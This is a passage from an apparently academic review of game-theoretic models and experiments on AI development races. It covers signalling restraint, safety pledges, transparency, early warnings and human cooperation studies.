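*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers the problem between states. In its scenario, the United States might develop AI powerful enough to dominate its adversaries indefinitely, and they might attack first to prevent it. The United States would then want to convince them that it would leave them alone. This reverses Fearon's game, because the state sending the signal has to show that it will not use force.

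In this model, state A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A sends a signal at a cost of m, and state B then decides whether to attack. An attack costs each side c. If B waits, A gains the power to dominate it. An aggressive A gets V from using that power, and B loses more than c. A restrained A gets nothing from using the power.

If B believes that A is restrained, a restrained A avoids the attack and saves c. An aggressive A also saves c and gets the chance to take V. The aggressive A therefore has more reason to send the signal, and in the basic model none of Quek's four kinds of cost separates the two.

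Tied hands and reducible costs can also keep the peace in another way. If A would forfeit at least V by using its power, even an aggressive A will not use it, so B no longer needs to know which type of state it faces. Sunk and instalment costs can't do this, because A bears them whether or not it dominates B. Patell and Guest find one exception to the main result. An aggressive A might prefer being attacked now to holding its advantage and leaving it unused, perhaps for fear that B would catch up. Tied hands and reducible costs can then separate the two types, if the forfeit is large enough.

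The result for sunk costs assumes that the signal costs both types the same, which rules out Spence's condition. Suppose instead that the signal is a delay that costs a restrained party 2 a month and an aggressive one 5. If c is 10 and V is 15, being believed is worth 10 to the restrained party and 25 to the aggressive one, so both will wait up to five months. If V is less than 15, some delay under five months is too long for the aggressive party but still worthwhile for the restrained one. Sunk costs can therefore work when the prize V is modest, but they fail when it is very large, as Patell and Guest expect it to be. They add that a sum that looks enormous today may look trivial to a country that powerful AI has made rich.

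A's intentions may also change once it has the power, for instance because new leaders take over. Let p be the chance that a restrained A turns aggressive. B will wait only if p is no more than c divided by what B would lose to an aggressive A. If B would lose c = 10 by attacking and 40 by being dominated, it attacks once it puts the chance above 25%. A forfeit larger than V would deter A whether it was aggressive from the start or became so later. The danger therefore arises mainly when B relies on A's good character, though Patell and Guest present it as a way for tied hands to fail.

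They are more hopeful about less extreme cases. Adversaries may doubt that such dominance is possible, or that the United States will achieve it or would use it against them. They may also expect to catch up in time. Several weak measures together might then reassure them enough to prevent an attack, even if none would do so alone.

The model is about states, which differ from developers in two ways. A developer that distrusts its rival can race but can't attack it. A developer that wins the race also still has to answer to courts, so a contract might bind it, whereas nothing would bind a dominant state. But the central difficulty is the same, because a reckless developer also gains more than a cautious one from being believed.

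One of Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas would suit companies. A state that deposits money can wait to get it back and then attack. They suggest that the state could instead keep AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, so the deposit could last indefinitely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the state broke the agreement. A developer could similarly run some of its chips in a neutral company's data centre for as long as the limit lasted.

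### One act, several audiences

A developer that delays a model cannot show the delay to its rivals alone. Customers, investors and regulators see it too, and each may reward or punish it. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that a signal's meaning depends on who receives it and how they respond, whatever the sender intended. Suppose a delay earns the developer gentler treatment from regulators, which is worth 4 to it, but also displeases investors, whose reaction leaves it 5 worse off. Together, these two reactions leave the developer 1 worse off.

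| Who responds to the delay | Total reward | A reckless developer waits up to | A cautious developer waits up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals | 10 | 2 months | 5 months |
| Rivals and customers | 16 | 3.2 months | 8 months |
| Rivals, customers and regulators | 20 | 4 months | 10 months |
| Rivals and investors | 5 | 1 month | 2.5 months |

Approval from customers and regulators makes a short delay less convincing, while disapproval from investors makes it more convincing. If only rivals and investors respond, a six-week delay is enough to identify a cautious developer, though waiting three months is no longer worthwhile for that developer. A rival therefore has to know how the other audiences reward or penalise the delay. A rival that does not know a regulator has privately offered favourable treatment may mistake a reckless developer for a cautious one.

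Another audience's reaction can also make a bare statement credible. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* studies leaders who each fear the other will back out of a deal. It finds that a leader can reveal good intentions just by announcing them, if firms under intense competition make costly adjustments because they expect the deal to go ahead. Something similar might happen if a developer announced a six-month pause and its customers signed contracts with other suppliers. The developer would lose business that it could not quickly win back, so one that meant to break the pause would have less reason to announce it.

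Rewards can also change what a signal means over time. Rosenstock points to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less useful once people aim at it. In a well-known story, a colonial government in India paid for dead cobras, and people began to breed them. If regulators or customers reward a high score on a safety test, developers will train their models for the test, and the score will be weaker evidence of how careful the developers are. Rosenstock therefore prefers signals that are hard to fake, such as a gazelle's high leap in front of a predator, which only a fit animal can make. Bright colours are easier to fake, since a harmless frog can have the same ones as a poisonous frog. By this standard, opening a company's computer logs to an inspector is better evidence than publishing a set of principles.

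Evidence that a developer takes precautions is often what it most wants to keep from competitors. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage points out that competitors would benefit from knowing this, because they would feel less pressure to cut corners. But the proof may give away trade secrets or weaken security. He suggests that neutral auditors could confirm a claim without passing on the evidence, and that a law could make every developer disclose the same information, so that none is disadvantaged by going first. Under such a law, competitors could still learn from what a developer discloses, but they could no longer learn from its willingness to disclose it.

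### When caution suits the leader

Critics of Amodei's essays pointed out that a slowdown would be convenient for Anthropic. Under Spence's condition, this suspicion matters if a developer would lose little by delaying, whatever its intentions. That can happen because the loss also depends on the developer's market position, and a developer with a long lead loses little by waiting.

Suppose a developer is six months ahead. Until its rivals catch up, each month of delay costs it 1, whether it is cautious or reckless. After that, each month costs a cautious developer 2 and a reckless one 5, as before. The first six months cost either kind 6. With 10 to gain, a reckless leader will then wait at most another 0.8 months, and a cautious one at most another two. Only a delay of between 6.8 and 8 months distinguishes them, so rivals learn nothing about the leader's intentions until its lead has gone.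 If the lead is ten months or more, no delay distinguishes them.

A leader gives up even less by calling for everybody to slow down, because a general slowdown may preserve its lead, so the call is poor evidence of its motives. A follower that fears disaster may still gain from mutual restraint, even if the leader proposed it for selfish reasons, although it would gain less from a limit that fixed it in second place.

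The details of the proposal may reveal more. A reckless leader might welcome the low threshold that Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking, since it would burden smaller companies. Such a leader would have much less reason to propose a limit on only the most capable models, because that limit would apply to the leader first.

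## Mathematical models of the AI race

The payoffs in a two-by-two game are fixed in advance. Economists and computer scientists have built models that derive the payoffs from what developers decide, such as how fast to go and how much safety work to skip. The results differ on whether developers should know more about each other, mainly because the models make different assumptions about what a developer learns and whether it can still react.

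### Why a visible rival can be dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses once how careful to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, the resulting disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 1 − e if another team's does. Here e is the team's enmity, or how much it minds losing, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

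Suppose two teams with e = 1 know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5, the follower could win by choosing just under 0.2. It would then have almost a 20% chance of success, rather than the 0 it gets from losing. The leader can only prevent this by cutting its safety to 0.3, because the follower would then have to abandon all precautions to win and would gain nothing. The chance of disaster is therefore 70%, and with a lead of 0.05 it would be 95%. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

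A team that knows only its own capability cannot react in this way. If it is strong, it is probably ahead and can be careful. Only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if the others are weak too. If teams don't know even their own capabilities, they all choose the same safety level s. Cutting s by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, which adds seε/µ to its expected payoff. But the team already wins with probability 1/n, where n is the number of teams, so the cut also reduces its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(en).

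For two teams with e = 1, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| µ | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

A high µ means skill matters more than cutting corners. When µ is 4, a team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if that capability is below 2, and both teams are that weak only a quarter of the time. If both teams know each other's capabilities as well as their own, they cut corners whenever they are within 1 of each other. This happens about 44% of the time, to excellent teams as well as poor ones.

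The ranking can reverse when losing matters less to the teams. If e is 0.5 and µ is 1, the chance of disaster is 42% when the teams know each other's capabilities and 56% when each knows only its own.

The result also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which luck also plays a part. A state whose score is higher by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m measures how decisive a lead is. In the paper's main example, when m is above 6, the race is more dangerous if each state knows both capabilities than if it knows only its own. When m is 6, a lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time and a lead of 0.5 wins 95%. When m is lower, luck matters more, and cutting corners improves a state's chances so little that even close rivals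 are fairly careful.

Armstrong and colleagues also count only the winner's precautions, although a losing developer may already have released dangerous models. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race becomes more dangerous when the loser's precautions matter too, because each side bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit. Under their formula, if both sides' precautions count equally, e is 0.9 and neither side knows its capability, each side's safety falls to 55% of its level when only the winner's precautions count, unless that level was already the maximum.

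### Who signs a safety pledge, and who enforces it

Developers make no promises in those two models. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds a pledge that developers may sign or refuse. In its model, 100 developers meet in pairs and race for about 100 rounds. A safe developer pays 1 per round for precautions and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one pays nothing and moves faster, for example at 1.5. Each pair shares a market worth 4 per round in proportion to their speeds, and the first to finish wins a prize of 10,000. An unsafe developer may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

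Two safe developers split the prize, which is worth 50 per round to each. Adding 2 from the market and subtracting 1 for precautions leaves 51. An unsafe developer racing a safe one wins the whole prize sooner, so its payoff before the risk is about 152 per round. With a 60% risk of disaster, the payoffs per round are:

| | B is safe | B is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A is safe** | 51, 51 | 0.6, 61 |
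| **A is unsafe** | 61, 0.6 | 31, 31 |

This game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the risk is above about 67%, being unsafe against a safe rival has a payoff of less than 51, and the game becomes a stag hunt.

Before racing, each developer can offer to sign a pledge to be safe. The pledge takes effect only if both sign, and those who offer pay a signing cost each round. Developers follow one of five strategies:

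| Strategy | Offers to sign? | Conduct | Punishes cheats? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | Yes | Safe if the other signs, otherwise unsafe | Yes |
| Free rider | Yes | Safe if the other signs, otherwise unsafe | No |
| Cheat | Yes | Always unsafe | No |
| Open racer | No | Always unsafe | No |
| Unsigned safe developer | No | Always safe | No |

Punishment slows both the cheater and the enforcer. In one version, the cheater's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5 and the enforcer's from 1 to 0.7, so the enforcer is now faster. In another, the cheater slows by the same amount but the enforcer's speed falls from 1 to 0, so punishing the cheater means giving up the race. Free riders avoid slowing down by leaving punishment to others.

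In the 60% example, two signers earn 51 each, minus the signing cost. A signer that meets an open racer also races, so both earn 31, but the signer still bears the signing cost. If that cost is 2 per round, signing becomes worthwhile once about 10% of the other developers sign, because a one-in-ten chance of gaining 20 then covers it. The first signer is therefore worse off for signing, and a higher signing cost means that more developers have to sign before anyone benefits. Cheats are also a threat because, if nobody punishes them, they earn 61 from each signer, more than signers earn from each other.

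Han and colleagues simulate developers that copy more successful strategies and occasionally try a different one at random. When an unsafe developer moves at 1.5, the results depend on the risk of disaster:

- Below about 33%, open racers dominate.
- Between about 33% and 78%, safety is better for the pair, but without a pledge or punishment developers learn to be unsafe. With the pledge, enforcers dominate the lower part of this range and unsigned safe developers the upper part.
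- Above 78%, developers are mostly safe without a pledge.

When punishing cheats heavily burdens the enforcer, some cheats survive. Punishment by an outside institution gives similar results to punishment by rivals, without burdening honest developers. The penalty still has to be large enough. Halving it from 1 to 0.5 weakens the results, and a cheat moving at a speed of 1.5 would then slow only to an honest developer's speed, still without taking precautions.

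Han and colleagues also compare the pledge with punishing every unsafe developer, including those that never promised to be safe. When such punishment is effective and burdens the punisher little, it makes developers safe even when the risk is low and both developers would earn more by being unsafe. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation, and they prefer the pledge because it leaves alone developers that race openly without promising safety.

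That conclusion is doubtful if a disaster would harm more than the developer that caused it. *To regulate or not* (2019), which set out the underlying race model, assumes that a disaster harms only the unsafe developer, and neither paper counts harm to the public. If either developer's disaster ruined both, and the two risks were independent, mutual safety would be better for the pair at any risk above about 19%, not 34%. Leaving open racers alone would then be a mistake over a much wider range of risks. The model also assumes that developers can detect a breach by the next round and slow down whoever committed it. Han and colleagues suggest damaging a cheat's reputation, but a developer that broke its pledge secretly would avoid both penalties.

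### Warnings that look like tactics

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) describes two AI laboratories, each with a private system for detecting danger, so one may discover a danger before the other. Each decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A rival that sees the evidence may suspect that the laboratory is exaggerating the danger to slow the rival down.

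The first result is a "hysteresis trap", in which laboratories wait for too high a level of risk before acting because they fear losing their place in the race. In an invented example, a laboratory would lose 20 points in a disaster, which a safety project would prevent. Each laboratory loses 2 points if both stop to do the project, but a laboratory that stops alone loses 8 because it falls behind. If they stop together, the project is worth doing when the chance of disaster is above 10%. For a laboratory that expects its rival to continue, the chance must be above 40%. Hysteresis means that the outcome depends on what happened before. At a risk of 25%, the two laboratories will continue what they were already doing, whether that was cooperating or racing.

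The second result is that a laboratory can undermine its own warning by disclosing evidence selectively. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and a test raises an alarm for 50% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If both laboratories agree on one test in advance and it raises an alarm, the rival's estimate should rise to 56%, enough for it to act alone. If the laboratory instead runs ten independent tests of this kind and reports only one that raised an alarm, the estimate should rise to just 28%, because a safe model would set off at least one of them 65% of the time.

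In the model, a warning is most credible when rivals are close to being able to verify the evidence themselves. A developer that is far ahead may see a danger first, but its warning will be less credible if its rivals have no AI model capable enough to reproduce the evidence. An outside evaluator with access to the leader's models could check the warning for them.

A visible accident would remove some of the suspicion, but developers might still race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that a limited disaster does little to slow a race in which the loser gets almost nothing. To slow such a race, the disaster would have to change the payoffs, for example by leading regulators to make developers pay for the harm they cause.

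### A race that developers can slow at any time

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that can change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety research advances on its own at a speed g, between 0 and 1. If the more advanced firm's capability gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability advances and shrink at rate β as its rival's does, with α larger than β. In the basic version, both firms see everything immediately. They can race, or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety research.

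Suppose the chance of disaster per unit of time is a constant λ whenever capability is ahead of safety. If both firms race instead of pacing themselves, each firm's profit growth rises by (1 − g)(α − β). If λ is below this amount, both firms prefer to race despite the danger, and neither will agree to slow down. A leader that slows while its rival keeps racing loses more growth, (1 − g)α, because its rival does not slow too. It will slow against a racing rival only if λ exceeds (1 − g)α. If λ is between the two thresholds, the firms are in a stag hunt, where each is willing to slow only if the other does.

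One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples has α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½. If the unit of time is a year, each firm's profits multiply by about 2.7 each year when both race. The two thresholds are then 0.5 and 1, or yearly chances of disaster of 39% and 63%. Faster safety research lowers both thresholds, because firms then give up less growth to keep pace with it.

The example also shows that a leader may refuse to slow down even when doing so would reduce its payoff only slightly. The leader's capability is 0.2, equal to the level of safety research, and the follower's is 0.1. If the leader slows down, the follower catches up after 0.2 years. If the follower then keeps racing, the leader's payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if the leader had raced throughout. This difference of about 1.5% is enough to make the leader race unless it expects the follower to slow down once it catches up.

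These thresholds assume that nothing is hidden. In the version with hidden work, a firm's progress becomes visible, and affects profits and risk, only when it deploys a model. Assuming a constant λ and Fudenberg and Koh's discount rate of 3 a year, their formula gives the longest delay at which mutual pacing remains an equilibrium:

| Chance of disaster in a year of racing | Longest delay before deployment |
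|---|---|
| Below 39% | None: pacing fails even without a delay |
| 45% | 1 month |
| 55% | 4 months |
| 59% | 7 months |
| 63% or more | Any length |

With any delay, mutual racing is also an equilibrium, however high the risk. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay by reporting on models before deployment.

### When transparency helps

Armstrong and colleagues find that information can make a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh find that it helps firms slow down. These findings are compatible. In the first model, teams learn how strong their rivals are and then choose their precautions once. The information can't help them keep an agreement, because they haven't made one and couldn't respond to a breach. In the second, a firm sees what its rival is doing and can start racing if the rival does.

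An evaluator would therefore do better to report whether a developer is keeping its promise than to publish how capable its models are. If the promise concerns safety procedures, the evaluator can easily report compliance without revealing capability. But if the promise is to limit capability, rivals can infer an upper bound on the models' capability from a report that the developer has complied.

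Even information about a rival's conduct can help or hinder an agreement to stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that cannot restart once they stop, and that learn only after a delay that the other has stopped. If the delay is long enough, both may race forever, because a firm that stops will fall far behind before its rival responds. Faster detection makes it safer to stop first, but it also reduces what a firm loses by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so each may prefer to go second. When each firm is moderately confident that its rival is rational and not bent on racing forever, somewhat faster detection can destroy an agreement to stop immediately, and still faster detection can restore it. When that confidence is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

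Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers laboratories that publish every capability finding immediately. They slow down to the pace they would have chosen together, because none can get ahead and each bears all of the danger its own research adds. Publishing everything requires laboratories to give up their technical secrets, a much greater sacrifice than letting an inspector confirm that they kept a promise.

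### When a pledge needs a penalty

As in the two-by-two games, whether a pledge needs a separate penalty depends on what a developer gains by being the only one to break it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms see each other's progress, the threat of a renewed race works like the threat of ending repeated dealings, and it is enough to enforce the pledge if the danger is above the lower threshold. In the 60% example from Han and colleagues, a developer that cheats wins the race before the honest one can benefit from responding, so the pledge needs a penalty that takes away the cheater's speed.

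*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level abilities. In the model, when the market is larger than a certain size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. The paper finds that commitment devices can improve outcomes in some circumstances.

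In Gan's model, one developer's voluntary restraint does little because the others still gain as much from speeding up. Three racing laboratories pass through the period of rapid AI progress in 18 months, while a common rule on how much they devote to research would extend it to 69 months. Gan describes the figures as illustrative, but the difference between them supports making pledges conditional on what rivals do.

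### When one developer is far ahead

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a large lead makes the race safer. Once the lead is at least e, it isn't worthwhile for the follower to catch up by skipping precautions, so the leader takes every precaution. But the model assumes that the race ends when the leader builds its AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which the race continues over time, and a larger gap increases the danger when enmity is high.

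In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader may slow down or race on, depending partly on how far capabilities have outrun safety research. If the gap is small, the leader can wait for the follower to catch up, and the two then advance together. If it is large, waiting would mean a long period of danger as well as the loss of the lead, so the leader races on. A developer that wanted to lead a slowdown would therefore have to do so early and accept losing its advantage. Critics accuse Amodei of wanting a different kind of slowdown, in which every company slows and the leader stays in front.

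All developers in the model by Han and colleagues start from the same position, so it cannot settle whether leaders and followers would be equally willing to sign a pledge. A follower with no hope of winning might sign gladly, while a leader that could finish first without neglecting safety might see no reason to sign.

### Numbers that nobody has measured

The researchers assume these parameters rather than measure them. *To regulate or not* cites a lack of sufficient data on the race as the reason for using a model. Han and colleagues chose a prize of 10,000 and a market of 4 per round. They acknowledge that people may learn how risky a technology is only after it is widely used. Nobody knows how much time a developer saves by skipping a given precaution, how much skipping it adds to the chance of disaster, or how much a lead of a few months is worth.

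Small changes in such numbers can reverse the advice. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, raising the yearly chance of disaster from 45% to 59% extends the tolerable delay in discovering a breach from one month to seven. The discount rate of 3 a year means that firms value a dollar of profit a year away at about five cents today. If the same parameters described 30 years instead of one, the discount rate would be an ordinary 10% a year and the tolerable delay would range from about two and a half years to 18. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so only evidence about real developers could show whether an inspector has weeks or years.

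## Experiments with people

Race models assume that developers work out which choice has the highest payoff and then make it. Researchers can test part of this assumption by giving volunteers similar choices with real money at stake. The volunteers aren't chief executives and the sums are small, but researchers know the payoffs exactly, unlike in the real race.

### A race for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited volunteers online and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each volunteer played one race as a company with a single competitor. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. If both chose safe development, each earned 1 point for the round. If both chose unsafe development, each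 earned 2. If only one chose unsafe development, that player earned 2.4 points and the other earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and was expected to last nine. The player who had gone furthest by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

The winner of a race, but not the losers, could still lose all their earnings from it. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner in the 60% group who had been unsafe in half the rounds therefore had a 30% chance of losing those earnings.

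For players who are either safe throughout or unsafe throughout, the expected earnings in points are:

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | 59 | 5 |
| **Always unsafe, maximum risk 10%** | 109 | 61 |
| **Always unsafe, maximum risk 60%** | 49 | 27 |
| **Always unsafe, maximum risk 90%** | 12 | 7 |

At 10%, unsafe development pays better whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, the game is a stag hunt. A player in the 60% race should choose safe development if the rival is more than about 68% likely to do so, while in the 90% race 3% is enough. People who calculated this way would have chosen safe development much more often in the 90% race than in the 60% race.

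From the second round on, participants chose unsafe development 64.0% of the time in the 10% race, 55.8% in the 60% race and 56.4% in the 90% race. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered the prediction that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, but the two groups differed by only 0.03 standard deviations. Participants' choices among gambles before the race didn't predict how often they chose unsafe development.

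The 10% group was less safe than the others by about a third of a standard deviation, but this is weak evidence that risk matters. Fernández Domingos and Han added the group later, after behaviour had differed from what their model predicted. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. The difference in safety isn't statistically significant in regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

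The 90% risk may have deterred so few people partly because a little cheating still raised a player's expected score. A player who is unsafe once in nine rounds beats an always-safe rival by half a step and has only a 10% chance of a setback, so they can expect about 99 points instead of the 59 from a tie. A developer would face a similar temptation if one forbidden training run could win the race. But this can't be the whole explanation, because participants were unsafe in more than half of their choices.

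### Reacting to a rival

After every round, participants saw what their competitor had done, and the competitor's move predicted their next choice better than the level of risk did. In the simplest analysis, a participant with a 50% chance of choosing the unsafe option after a safe move by the competitor would have about a 70% chance after an unsafe one. The preregistered model allows for some pairs being more reckless than others. In that model, the increase is only from 50% to 57% for a participant whose own last move was safe, and it just misses statistical significance.

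The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect depends on what both players did in the previous round. Suppose a participant would be unsafe 50% of the time when level with the rival. The fullest analysis implies these figures for the same participant one step behind:

| Previous round | Chance of an unsafe choice when one step behind |
|---|---|
| Both safe | 57% |
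| Participant safe, rival unsafe | 52% |
| Participant unsafe, rival safe | 46% |
| Both unsafe | 45% |

People who were behind were less safe mainly when both players had just made safe moves. That result is statistically significant only if the analysis also includes each participant's first move (p = 0.048, against 0.11 without it). After making an unsafe move themselves, people who were behind were, if anything, slightly safer than those who were level. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their registered predictions had failed, and they warn against interpreting the patterns as cause and effect.

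If the first row of the table is right, returning to safe conduct may not be enough to repair a broken agreement. A player who is behind when both have just been safe must have fallen behind earlier, when the rival was unsafe more often, and may still want to catch up. A developer that had broken a limit might therefore have to give up the lead it had gained as well as promise not to break the limit again.

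### Practice makes people respond to incentives

Participants in the race experiment had only one race, so they could not apply what they learned to another. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) show how much such experience can matter. They pooled data from 15 papers on the prisoner's dilemma, covering 2,415 people and 157,170 choices. In most of the experiments, each pair played repeated rounds, with a fixed chance of continuing after each one. When the game ended, people started again with new partners. About two-thirds of the choices came from papers that Dal Bó or Fréchette had co-written, but the main results also hold in the other researchers' data.

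In the opening round of their first game, 51% of people cooperated when the payoffs and the chance of another round made lasting cooperation an equilibrium, and 34% did when they didn't. By the seventh game, the first figure had barely changed, at 49%, but the second had fallen to 14% as people learned to stop cooperating where cooperation couldn't last.

Dal Bó and Fréchette's estimates, applied to the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, give the following rates of restraint in the first round. The second column shows how likely a rival must be to hold back from the start until it is cheated before a player gains by doing the same.

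| Chance of another round | Trust needed | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restraint never pays | 43% | 20% | 10% |
| 50% | 100% | 51% | 43% | 43% |
| 75% | 20% | 56% | 56% | 64% |
| 90% | 6% | 58% | 63% | 75% |

Beginners barely respond to the prospect of future dealings. After 14 games, the same prospect raises restraint from 10% to 75%.

Even experienced players often fail to cooperate when they could sustain it. In three of the treatments, the chance of another round was 87.5% and lasting cooperation was an equilibrium. By the seventh game, the rate of cooperation in the first round was 86% in one of these treatments but 30% and 35% in the other two, where both the gain from cheating and the loss from being cheated were larger. The loss matters because people can't be sure what their partner will do. Dal Bó and Fréchette find high cooperation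 only where cooperating is worthwhile even for someone with considerable doubts about the other player.

In the laboratory, the payoff for being cheated strongly affects whether people try to cooperate, even though it doesn't appear in the calculation of whether repeated dealings can sustain restraint. This supports the advice of Askell and colleagues to protect a developer that holds back alone. A conditional pledge that lets a developer resume work soon after a rival cheats might therefore achieve more than the equilibrium calculation implies.

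### Who believes a costly signal

Spence's theory requires senders to choose signals that fit their intentions and receivers to draw the right conclusion. Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, tested both with games played for money, online and in a laboratory. Players randomly given more reason to stand firm were more likely to pay a sunk cost to show it. But receivers were just as likely to back down without the costly signal as with it. Threats that cost nothing deterred 51% of those who received them online and 56% in the laboratory.

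The signal in those games had a low cost, 2 on a scale of 10. In later work, Quek tested four kinds of cost, each at three levels. He asked 1,707 American adults to read about a country that threatens war over territory and to rate, from 0 to 6, how likely it was to carry out the threat. Each person saw one kind of cost at one level.

| Kind of cost | No cost | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
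| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A high sunk cost clearly made the threat more credible than no cost, and tied hands had a smaller effect (p = 0.035). The increase for instalment costs could easily be due to chance (p = 0.147). A low cost helped only if it was refundable, and otherwise lowered the rating slightly, though not significantly. Quek, following Fearon, suggests that a half-hearted signal may reveal a lack of resolve.

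The ratings are better for comparing costs within a row than for comparing rows. A threat with no cost is the same in all four rows, yet its rating ranges from 3.11 to 4.45, presumably because the wording differs. That gap is larger than the effect of a high cost in every row except the last.

For developers, the results favour a refundable deposit over a small sacrifice that can't be recovered. A rival might see a one-week delay as no more credible than a press release. But Quek's participants were judging threats, and they were told exactly what each signal cost, whereas a rival would have to estimate the cost of a delay.

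### Promises before play

Receivers can also make the opposite mistake and trust a costly promise too much. In *Real-effort and Communication*, Bradley (2024) had people make promises that took different amounts of effort to send. Recipients trusted the laborious promises more often, although they didn't say they believed them more when asked directly. The people who sent the laborious promises weren't significantly more trustworthy.

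Charging for messages may also keep useful ones from being sent. *Cheap Talk is not Cheap* (Aghadadashli, Kirchsteiger and Legros) compared free and costly messages before a game in which some players would gain by coordinating. Given the same pattern of messages, those players were more willing to cooperate when messages were costly. But people sent more messages when messages were free, and some people keep their promises even when nothing forces them to. Overall, free messages led to more coordination on the good outcome. This is encouraging for public statements such as the employees' letter, at least if the developers are in a stag hunt.

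Charness, Fréchette and Qin (2007), in *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, tested binding promises, unlike the nonbinding ones above. Before playing, each person chose how much they would have to pay the other player if that player cooperated. People cooperated much more often when they could make such offers, and mutual cooperation was most likely when the two offers were equal.

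Suppose that A and B each promise to pay the other 2½ for holding back in the same prisoner's dilemma. If only A races, it still owes B 2½, so the payoffs are the same as when a cheat forfeits a deposit to its injured rival. But with a deposit the injured developer has to show that its rival cheated, whereas with a promised payment each developer has to show that it held back itself, which gives it a reason to let inspectors in. In the experiment, the organisers knew what everyone had done and enforced the payments. Developers would need an inspector to check what each of them had done and a court or escrow agent to enforce the payments.

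### Role-playing the race

Laboratory games give people two or three options. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes a looser exercise called Intelligence Rising. A typical game has 8 to 12 players in four teams, two playing governments and two playing AI companies. Each turn, the teams divide their research effort and choose up to two policy actions, which they invent themselves and may keep secret. A facilitator decides what happens.

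The paper draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. The companies generally ended up racing each other. They told governments that safety was important but often gave it low priority internally. Cooperation usually came only when a government imposed it, for example through nationalisation or a public-private partnership. Even after teams agreed to slow down and work on safety, deception was common and trust was hard to establish. Teams also often stole each other's research secrets or model weights (the files that contain a trained model), a form of cheating that a limit on training runs would not cover.

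These findings are exploratory. They are based on what three facilitators remembered and agreed on afterwards, with written records for only 17 of the games. The facilitators also helped design the game, ruled on players' actions and co-wrote the paper. Many players already worked on AI risk or were training to, and may have expected a race. There was no comparison group, and the summary of recurring behaviour doesn't give the number of agreements that held or failed. The games are most useful as a source of ideas about how players might get round an agreement.

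### From volunteers to boards

The 56% is not a forecast of how often developers will cut corners, because participants were playing for £2 and a setback cost them only their own winnings. A chief executive could lose a company and harm people outside it, which might encourage more careful calculation but might also make the fear of losing much stronger. None of these experiments varied the stakes enough to test either effect.

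Executives also differ from online volunteers, though this may matter less than one would expect. Quek cites a 2018 study by Yarhi-Milo, Renshon and Kertzer in which a sample of elites responded to costly signals much as the general public did. That is some reassurance about how individuals judge signals, but a board decides as a group, after hearing from lawyers and large investors.

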